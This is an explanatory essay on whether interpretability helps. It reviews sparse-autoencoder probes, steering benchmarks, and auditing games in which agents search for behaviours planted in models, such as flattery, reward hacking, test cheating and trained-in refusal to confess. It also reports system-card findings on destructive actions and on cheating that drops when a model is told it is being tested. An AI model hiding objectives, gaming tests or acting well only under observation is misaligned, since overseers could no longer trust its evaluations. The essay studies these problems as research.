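A linear probe uses an activation to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. Engineers run the model on labelled examples and look for weights that separate the two groups. Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the average was (3, 1, 0) for harmful requests and (1, 1, 2) for harmless ones. The simplest probe uses the difference between these averages, (2, 0, −2), as its weights. A new request with the activation (2.5, 1, 0.5) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 4, and one with (1, 1, 1.5) scores −1, so the first is more likely to be harmful. Other probes find their weights by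 logistic regression.

A steering vector is a similar list of numbers that engineers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. If they subtract the activations for neutral texts from those for cheerful texts and add a multiple of the difference, the model's replies should become more cheerful.

Both methods require someone to choose in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, which makes it attractive for finding faults that nobody suspects. It is a small network that engineers train, without labelled examples, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Each direction has a unit, called a latent, that records how much of that direction the activation contains. One autoencoder in the studies below had about 131,000 latents, of which 114 were active on an average token. A language model then labels a latent, for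 example as "mentions of living rooms", based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

The training favours latents that rebuild the activations accurately, but it does not ensure that they match the concepts the model uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the latents against.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if the latents capture real concepts, they should improve results on some practical task. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline had run on the front page, and predicted the answers from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For the autoencoder probes, they applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. As baselines, they applied five standard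 methods, including logistic regression, directly to the activations.

A team that tries many autoencoders and reports the one with the best test score will overstate how useful autoencoders are. To avoid this, the researchers simulated an engineer who chooses a method for each task by its score on separate validation data, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the engineer's results. With plenty of training data, the engineer would have chosen an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes would have slightly lowered the average test score.

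The researchers had expected the latents to help more when data were poor, but found no average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer was 19 times as common as the other. Autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression when the researchers flipped some of the training labels, and often did worse when they changed the style or language of the test texts. The latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at recognising that phrase in English sentences, but 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so its label was plausible but too broad.

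An earlier study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset when the probes could use every token of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues also let the probes use every token, the share of tasks on which the autoencoder probe outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent once they gave the baseline a better way of combining information from all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

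In a 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The 4,046 training examples also included harmless prompts that quoted harmful text, such as ones asking how many words the text contained. The team tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

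The linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on these new prompts. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Those with about 20 latents did well on prompts like the training examples but clearly worse on the new ones. The researchers had predicted that probes with few latents would do better on new prompts, because they should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

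Part of the reason is that the autoencoders lose information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that accidental patterns may have latents of their own. They could not tell which explanation mattered most. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

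This result is evidence against sparse autoencoders, but it supports looking inside models, because the winning probe also reads activations. Smith and colleagues expect such probes to take little compute when used to monitor models for unsafe behaviour. However, all the methods they compared used activations, so the experiment does not show whether a classifier that read only the prompts would have done as well.

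Autoencoders were more helpful for finding mistakes in the data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, and the cleaner data also helped the linear probe. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

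Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, where ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop. They could have found this without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens of other text and seeing what it responded to most. In another dataset, which labelled sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, at least two of three language models gave a different answer from the label for a quarter of the sentences. An ordinary probe also exposed many of these errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, a single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, probably because nobody had trained the latent on the wrong labels.

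### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that a good probe can still be a bad steering vector. It tested methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. The detection task was to recognise texts that contained the concept, and the steering task was to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

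Another language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets an overall score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is also zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets zero.

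The simplest way to steer was to put a written instruction in front of the user's request. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
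| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Evidently, a direction that helps detect a concept is not always one the model uses to produce it. The more strongly the researchers applied any of the steering vectors, the worse the model followed its instructions.

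Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' results partly to poor labels, which often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. The concepts came from the autoencoders' own list of labels, so accurate labels should have given the autoencoders an advantage. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which supports their explanation. But choosing latents this way did not improve steering, so wrong labels cannot be the whole problem.

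The detection task is a poor test of the value of looking inside a model, because a program that only counted words scored 0.914. A language model wrote the texts that contained the concepts, and its typical phrasing probably made many of those texts easy to identify.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, raised the autoencoders' steering score close to LoRA's on the same benchmark by using labelled examples to select and label latents. This suggests that autoencoders contain better steering directions than Wu and colleagues had found. But the method loses much of the autoencoders' original appeal, since someone again has to supply examples of the concept. LoRA also scored below prompting on both models in the original results, so an engineer who only wants to change what a model writes would still do better to prompt it.

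Prompting is a natural baseline for steering because the engineer knows what the model should do and can ask for it. Prompting is a less obvious way to find faults that nobody has thought of or that the model has learned to hide.

### Audits with a known answer

In 2025, Anthropic ran a version of Hubinger's auditing game in which human teams investigated a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

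These games show that people can uncover hidden behaviour, but four teams and one model are too few to establish how much any one tool contributed. The same people also cannot play again, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, because it can start afresh for every game.

Researchers trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, expressing scepticism about AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model, by a milder or a stronger method, not to admit the behaviour when asked. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

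The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | The model continues many pieces of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
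| Automated user simulation | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The model continues answers that have already been started for it | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The agent sees an extra answer, steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal state. Each uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collect the responses. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it did no better than with chat alone.

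Tools that use internal states helped with some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder training against confessing, the agent's average success rate was 46.9 percent with five such tools, compared with 40.2 percent with chat alone. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training against confessing, the agent's success rate was three to four points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

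Tools that look inside models had one notable success, on a document-trained model with the milder training that opposed AI regulation. The agent identified this opposition in only one of 16 investigations by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because latents about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with automated text completion and in 15 with automated prefilling, so looking inside the model was unnecessary.

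The high score for text completion is partly due to how the researchers planted the behaviours. The tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents describing their own faults, but these models may simply be reproducing the documents. A fault that arises by accident will not usually come with such documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool scored more than 2.1 points above chat.

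### When the auditor is an agent

Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that the agent often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the investigations where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

Other tools misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, had a similar effect. When the agent could read them, it questioned the model directly about a third as often as before, and its success rate fell to 30.9 percent.

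The agent could also see the right evidence and fail to understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed the agent latents closely related to this behaviour, about the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for the cheating. The data scientists who invented reasons for odd charts in Kaur and colleagues' experiment had much the same difficulty.

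The comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoder. The agent could give the automated tools a hint about what to try, but it received only a fixed set of autoencoder readings from 50 general prompts and could not request readings for its own prompts. This limit matters for behaviours that appear only in particular situations. One model gave purely positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the tools that use internal states helped the agent find this. The general prompts may never have activated the relevant latents.

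A more capable agent might also make better use of the same evidence. Natural language autoencoders, which describe internal states in sentences, may be easier for agents to use. Their developers report that agents equipped with them did better than baselines in an audit of one intentionally misaligned model. But planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's internal states.

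### What interpretability has added before a release

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was Anthropic's first to include tools from interpretability research. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic was also experimenting with sparse autoencoders and with activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The audited models have no planted fault, so nobody can check the findings against a known answer.

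Some findings mainly add an interpretation to behaviour that was already visible. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Reading the transcripts was enough to discover this. From its interpretability analysis, Anthropic also concluded that the model was aware that the actions were transgressive. If that is right, it is useful, because clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding but not a violation that the model already recognises as one.

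Other findings come from experiments that require access to the model's internals. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, researchers derived vectors for emotions from stories about characters who felt them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones made it take fewer. This is better evidence than a label on a latent because the researchers changed the internal state and observed the effect. The summary also describes a tool that translates activations into sentences, which may contain fabrications. The researchers treated a concept as well supported if it appeared consistently across many tokens, but a systematic error in the tool could also appear consistently.

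The strongest case for looking inside a model is that it may recognise a test without saying so. A model that behaves well only because it believes it is being tested may behave differently after release. Another summary of the same card, *Overview*, reports that in about 29 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a more demanding measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked a belief about being tested to a specific choice by the model. Forty-three percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

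These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong. It objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the belief's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader who learns that 43 percent of the audit was affected cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

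In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the outside tester peralice estimated such an effect from outputs alone, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one task, and it covers only the case where someone tells the model about the test. To learn how often a model suspects a test without being told about it or mentioning it, researchers still need some way to read its internal state.

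Cases where interpretability changed a judgement about whether a model was safe to release are harder to find. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which was evidence about models' behaviour.

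Outside reviewers have mostly had to rely on what Anthropic wrote. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was but did not test the models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was low, but called such risk ratings ultimately "a function of vibes".

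The most relevant review is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That argument doesn't depend on anything found inside the models, and it will become weaker as their capabilities grow.

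## What could replace explanations that do not help?

An organisation that gets little from explanations of an opaque model can replace the model with one that people can read, or keep it and look for other evidence that it is safe and fair. Cynthia Rudin argued for replacing it in 2018, and the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued for something close to the second option in 2020. If a hospital had a neural network that predicted well but that nobody could read, Rudin would have the hospital try to build a readable model. Krishnan would ask what the hospital hoped to learn by reading a model.

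### Why Rudin would stop explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input could replace it. An explanation that agrees on only 90 percent of inputs is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a person reading the explanation for a single input can't tell whether it is right. The argument works best against explanations that are small models imitating a large one. The problem with a SHAP chart, which isn't meant to stand in for the model, is how much it leaves out.

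A simple model can also mislead when its predictions closely match those of the model it is meant to explain. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula is a trade secret, in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so race may have compensated for the linear model's errors in handling them, even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin would call a model like ProPublica's a summary of predictions instead of an explanation.

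### Does a readable model predict worse?

Rudin's main evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and simplicity also concerns COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, presents an algorithm called CORELS that looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

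With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. This is the list that CORELS found most often:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
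4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The researchers used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, and tested the method ten times, each time on a different tenth of the records. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information, was right 66.0 percent of the time. Results varied by nearly two points from one test to the next, so the two were about equally accurate. In a similar comparison, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time, a logistic regression 68 percent, and ordinary study participants 64 percent.

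These are low scores. Since 46 percent of the people in the Broward County records faced a new charge, predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right 54 percent of the time. The tie may mean only that the records contain little that any model could use.

A long questionnaire also creates errors that a comparison of formulas leaves out. If staff get each of 130 answers wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, the probability of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 percent. Rudin also suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Anyone who read the four rules would see at once that they omit it too.

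Credit scoring provides a second example. In 2018, FICO supplied data for a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several methods on the same 23 features:

| Model | Test accuracy | AUC |
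|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects the earlier ones) | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (readable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The accuracies vary by about two points between test sets, so most of these models are about equally good. A single decision tree with seven endpoints was also right about 72 percent of the time.

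There is a mathematical reason to expect such ties. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. Suppose that every complex model is within some distance δ of a simple one, where distance measures how much two models differ. If several good models are more than 2δ apart, no simple model can be within δ of two of them, so each must have a different simple model near it. If the set of good models contains 40 such models and every model within δ of them, it therefore contains at least 40 simple ones.

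The proof depends heavily on the assumption that simple neighbours exist. Rudin and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that decision trees can approximate any function, but a tree that needs thousands of branches is not simple. They find that for data in tables, trees about five questions deep are often enough. This empirical result may not hold for images or text.

Models are more likely to perform equally well when outcomes are noisy. If two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes, no model can predict both correctly, and a complex model is apt to learn chance patterns in the training data. Credit scorers saw such ties long ago. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts how Hoadley, of the company that became FICO, found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data.

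Readability sometimes improves accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions, and correcting these led to significantly better predictions.

Most of these examples come from Rudin's own group and from problems where nobody predicts very well. The pneumonia project shows that choosing a readable model can reduce accuracy, and that the size of the loss depends on which readable models are available. In the 1990s the team accepted lower accuracy in order to use a simple weighted sum. The graphs that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 came close to the old neural network's score on data from the same project, though perhaps not on the same patients.

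### Where readable models fall short

Short rule lists don't suit images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin's group has built neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network finds a head and a throat similar to ones it has stored, and adds up the similarities. The network calculates its answer from these comparisons, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can see which throat the network matched but still can't see how it measured the similarity.

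Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, examines a network of this type that judges whether lumps in mammograms are malignant. Radiologists had an AUC of 0.91, about 0.07 higher than the network's. Only a comparison with an unrestricted network would show how much performance was lost by making the network readable. Grote still considers such hybrids the most promising approach in medicine, but doubts that regression models or decision trees could replace the best networks. He also asks if an explanation's faithfulness depends on whether developers build it into a network's last layers or place it on top.

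For language, the gap is wider. None of Rudin's examples is a language model, and a list of rules can't summarise a patient's notes.

Readable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules or the best whole-number scores is computationally hard, although CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Someone who knows the field has to choose meaningful features, and many organisations have nobody with the training. Companies have another reason to avoid these models, since few customers would pay for four rules they could copy. Rudin therefore suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

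People can understand a model's individual decisions even when the model is large. Suppose a lender's model consists of several hundred conditions, any one of which leads to a refusal. An applicant with a recent late payment and a high share of overdue accounts needs to see only the condition that combines those two facts, because it is a complete reason for the refusal regardless of the other conditions.

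People can see how a model works and still fail to use that information well. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's coefficients were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes, and data scientists with readable graphs overlooked most of the faults that Kaur and colleagues had put in the data. A readable model solves the problem of faithfulness, because people see what the model computes, but someone still has to notice that a rule is dangerous.

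Readers may also draw the wrong lesson from a readable model. In the FICO data, scrambling a feature called the external risk estimate raised the error measure of the boosted trees by 18 percent but that of the readable two-layer model by only 1 percent. Someone who studied only the readable model might conclude that the estimate gives lenders little information about borrowers. Rudin and colleagues see this variety among good models as an opportunity. Software can now list all the good small trees for a dataset, such as the 1,365 best for the Florida records, and users can choose one that fits their idea of fairness or agrees with what they know. A doctor could reject every tree that treats asthma as protective, but only if the doctor thought to check for this.

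The belief that Rudin disputes is still common. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a recent study of how heart specialists view AI explanations, assumes that the best-performing medical models are typically less transparent. According to a recent review, *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, post-hoc methods dominate clinical AI.

### Pursuing the goal directly

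Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the assumption that there is an important black box problem to solve. Like Lipton, Krishnan finds that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and adds that without one, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few rules, makes an algorithm interpretable.

Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from a justification for it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, quotes the comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be accurate without giving anyone a reason to believe the answer. The distinction also applies to readable models. The rule list shows exactly why it predicts a new charge for a 19-year-old man, but only its record of accurate predictions could justify acting on that prediction.

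People usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justified belief or non-discrimination. Krishnan recommends stating that goal and considering every way to reach it, instead of treating interpretability, which is one possible solution, as the goal itself.

ProPublica's investigation shows how this can work for fairness. Besides fitting its linear model, ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what people later did. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been misclassified as higher risk. This comparison needed only scores and later records, so Rudin's objection to the linear model does not apply to it.

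The comparison could not show where the imbalance came from, but the readable model helped explain it. The CORELS lists don't mention race, yet they also wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white defendants. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 recorded crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants, so rules about age and prior offences could produce the imbalance by themselves. Neither method shows whether it is unfair for a court to use such rules.

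Another goal is to reconcile human and machine judgement. If a hospital records every case in which a doctor and a model disagree, and the model turns out to be right in 140 of the first 200, the hospital has reason to take the model seriously in the next disagreement, even if no one can explain it. This approach is weakest for rare diseases, where a hospital might see only two or three disagreements a year.

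In each example, someone had to know what to count. ProPublica compared defendants by race because racial bias was an obvious concern. A comparison would have shown the pneumonia networks' pattern only if someone had asked how asthmatic patients would do without intensive care. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

### Can validation protect patients?

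In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue that in medicine, current methods are unlikely to give doctors a sound basis for trusting a prediction about an individual patient, and that rigorous validation protects patients more directly. Internal validation tests a model on held-back patients from the source of its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. They accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but a doctor looking at a heat map for a single patient can only guess whether it makes sense.

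Grote describes a related argument by the philosopher Alex London. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that patients benefit. A hospital could likewise give a model's advice to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns regulators that many of the AI devices cleared in the United States are opaque, so requiring explanations for them would at present mean requiring post-hoc ones.

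Grote doubts that models resemble drugs closely enough for the comparison to hold. People often assume that a drug that works in a trial will work for similar patients elsewhere, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. This is a reason to validate a model at every new site, but it does not show that explanations would have helped.

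The asthma rule is harder to detect through validation. Neither internal nor external validation would detect it at a hospital that sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A trial in which the model decided who was admitted could have revealed it, but only after asthmatic patients had gone without care they needed. Even then, the average result might have improved while those patients did worse, so the researchers would have had to analyse asthmatic patients separately to find out.

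Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that validation and explanation can be used together. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial, since trials are slow and expensive. After release, doctors could report explanations that look wrong. Cinà and colleagues expect this to work better with health records than with images, because a glucose level has a clear meaning, whereas an image explanation can highlight a kidney without showing what the network recognised there.

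They do not measure how many faults doctors would catch this way. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study caught few, even when questions directed them to the right chart. A low rate might still be useful if thousands of doctors saw the explanations, since a single report about asthma could start an investigation. Someone would also have to separate that report from the false alarms.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a recent systematic review, found that external validation was uncommon. It also warns that a model could remain accurate at a new site while relying on different features, which accuracy figures would not show. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* calls for testing models on outside and future patients, and for testing explanations by comparing people with and without them while the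 AI's predictions stay the same.

### Which remedy for which decision?

The case for readable models is strongest where the data are a table of meaningful facts and outcomes are hard to predict, as in lending and bail. Readable models seem to lose little or no accuracy there, and they partly fill a gap in validation. A bank can't check its refusals against outcomes, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid, but a readable model lets it check whether the rule behind the refusals makes sense. Rudin's weaker proposal would suit lending and bail, because it would let a bank or a court see what it gained from a secret formula.

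No short list of rules can interpret medical images, but a biopsy or a later scan often reveals the right answer. This makes it possible and informative to validate a model separately for each hospital and type of patient. Risk scores based on health records call for both a readable model and a trial. Doctors can check the model for patterns like the asthma rule, and the trial can show whether patients are better off.

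Large language models fit neither proposal well. Nobody can read them as a whole, and they have too many uses for any list of tests to cover. Direct testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often on one task when told in its prompt that the task was part of a benchmark, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This gives developers a reason to keep working on tools that read internal states, even though simpler methods have done better in most comparisons so far.

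## How should a test of usefulness be set up?

To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers must first decide who will use it, for what task, and what those people would do without it. Chen and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in 2021 and later published a revised version in ACM Queue. They compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a fracture and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. They want researchers to establish which narrow question each method can answer, instead of offering explanations as a solution to "debugging" or "trust".

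### The tennis racket

In the running example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. She tells a researcher who develops explanation methods that she suspects a particular bug, in which the model reports a tennis racket because the photograph shows a person, not because it shows a racket. They narrow the problem from debugging to false associations, and then to associations between two objects that usually appear together. They leave out objects that rarely appear together because it is harder to tell from a few photographs whether the model depends on one of them.

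After their fraud-detection experiments, Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts who had taken part. The analysts said the explanations had drawn their attention to parts of an order, but they also wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions. They suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that they would not have to read the whole order. If the team had known this beforehand, it could have tested a different tool.

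Chen and colleagues would next have the data scientist show that simpler diagnostics are not enough. For decisions made with a model's advice, the model's confidence is one such diagnostic. In the racket example, she could collect photographs of people without rackets and of rackets lying on benches. If the model reported a racket in most of the photographs of people without one, she would have her answer without an explanation. An explanation is worth trying if she can't find enough of these photographs.

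In the example, the team develops a method that finds which patches of a photograph would have to change for the model to stop reporting a racket. The team displays these patches as a heat map and compares the method with GradCAM. The comparison assumes that the patches that would have to change are also those that mattered most to the original answer, which may be false. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers often use a method for a question it was not designed to answer, without noticing the assumption. For example, a positive SHAP score for income does not mean that a higher income would raise the model's output.

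The team tests faithfulness before usefulness, because it is cheaper. It checks whether changing the marked patches changes the model's answer. Even if it does, the team still doesn't know whether the heat map will help anyone find the fault. To test that, it trains some models on photographs in which rackets and people appear together and others on photographs in which they don't, and confirms which models have learned the shortcut. Data scientists then look at the explanations and try to identify those models. If the methods with better faithfulness scores also help people more, later teams can use the scores to discard poor methods before paying for a study.

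In the example, the data scientists see one explanation or the other, so the test can't show whether either is better than no explanation. Davis, Glenski and colleagues, in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend comparing up to four conditions: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model, and the person with the model and the explanation. Researchers should randomly choose which participants get the explanation. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the explanation's effect, and the model-alone condition shows whether it might be better to automate the task.

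### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Chen and colleagues suggest running a simulation first. In the tennis racket example, a program could measure how much of each heat map's weight falls on the person. If the share were 40 percent for models with the shortcut and 39 percent for models without it, a data scientist would have little chance of telling the two kinds of model apart.

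*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general method that replaces the user with a machine-learning model. The researchers generate many cases, each containing exactly what a participant would see and the right answer to the question the participant would be asked. They train the simulated user on some of the cases and test it on the rest, once with each explanation method and once without an explanation. If an explanation does not improve the simulated user's accuracy, it probably contains little information that would help a person.

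The team tried this on three tasks and compared the results with those from people. For the task of predicting outputs, the human results come from Hase and Bansal's experiment. For the other two, the team recruited 20 people per condition online.

| Task | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a model's output | No explanation | 82% | 71% |
| | Anchor | 89% | 76% |
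| | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| Say whether raising a feature would raise the output | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| | Additive model's graphs | 64% | 46% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| Detect badly filled-in missing values | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Additive model's graphs | 100% | 64% |
| | SHAP | 100% | 67% |

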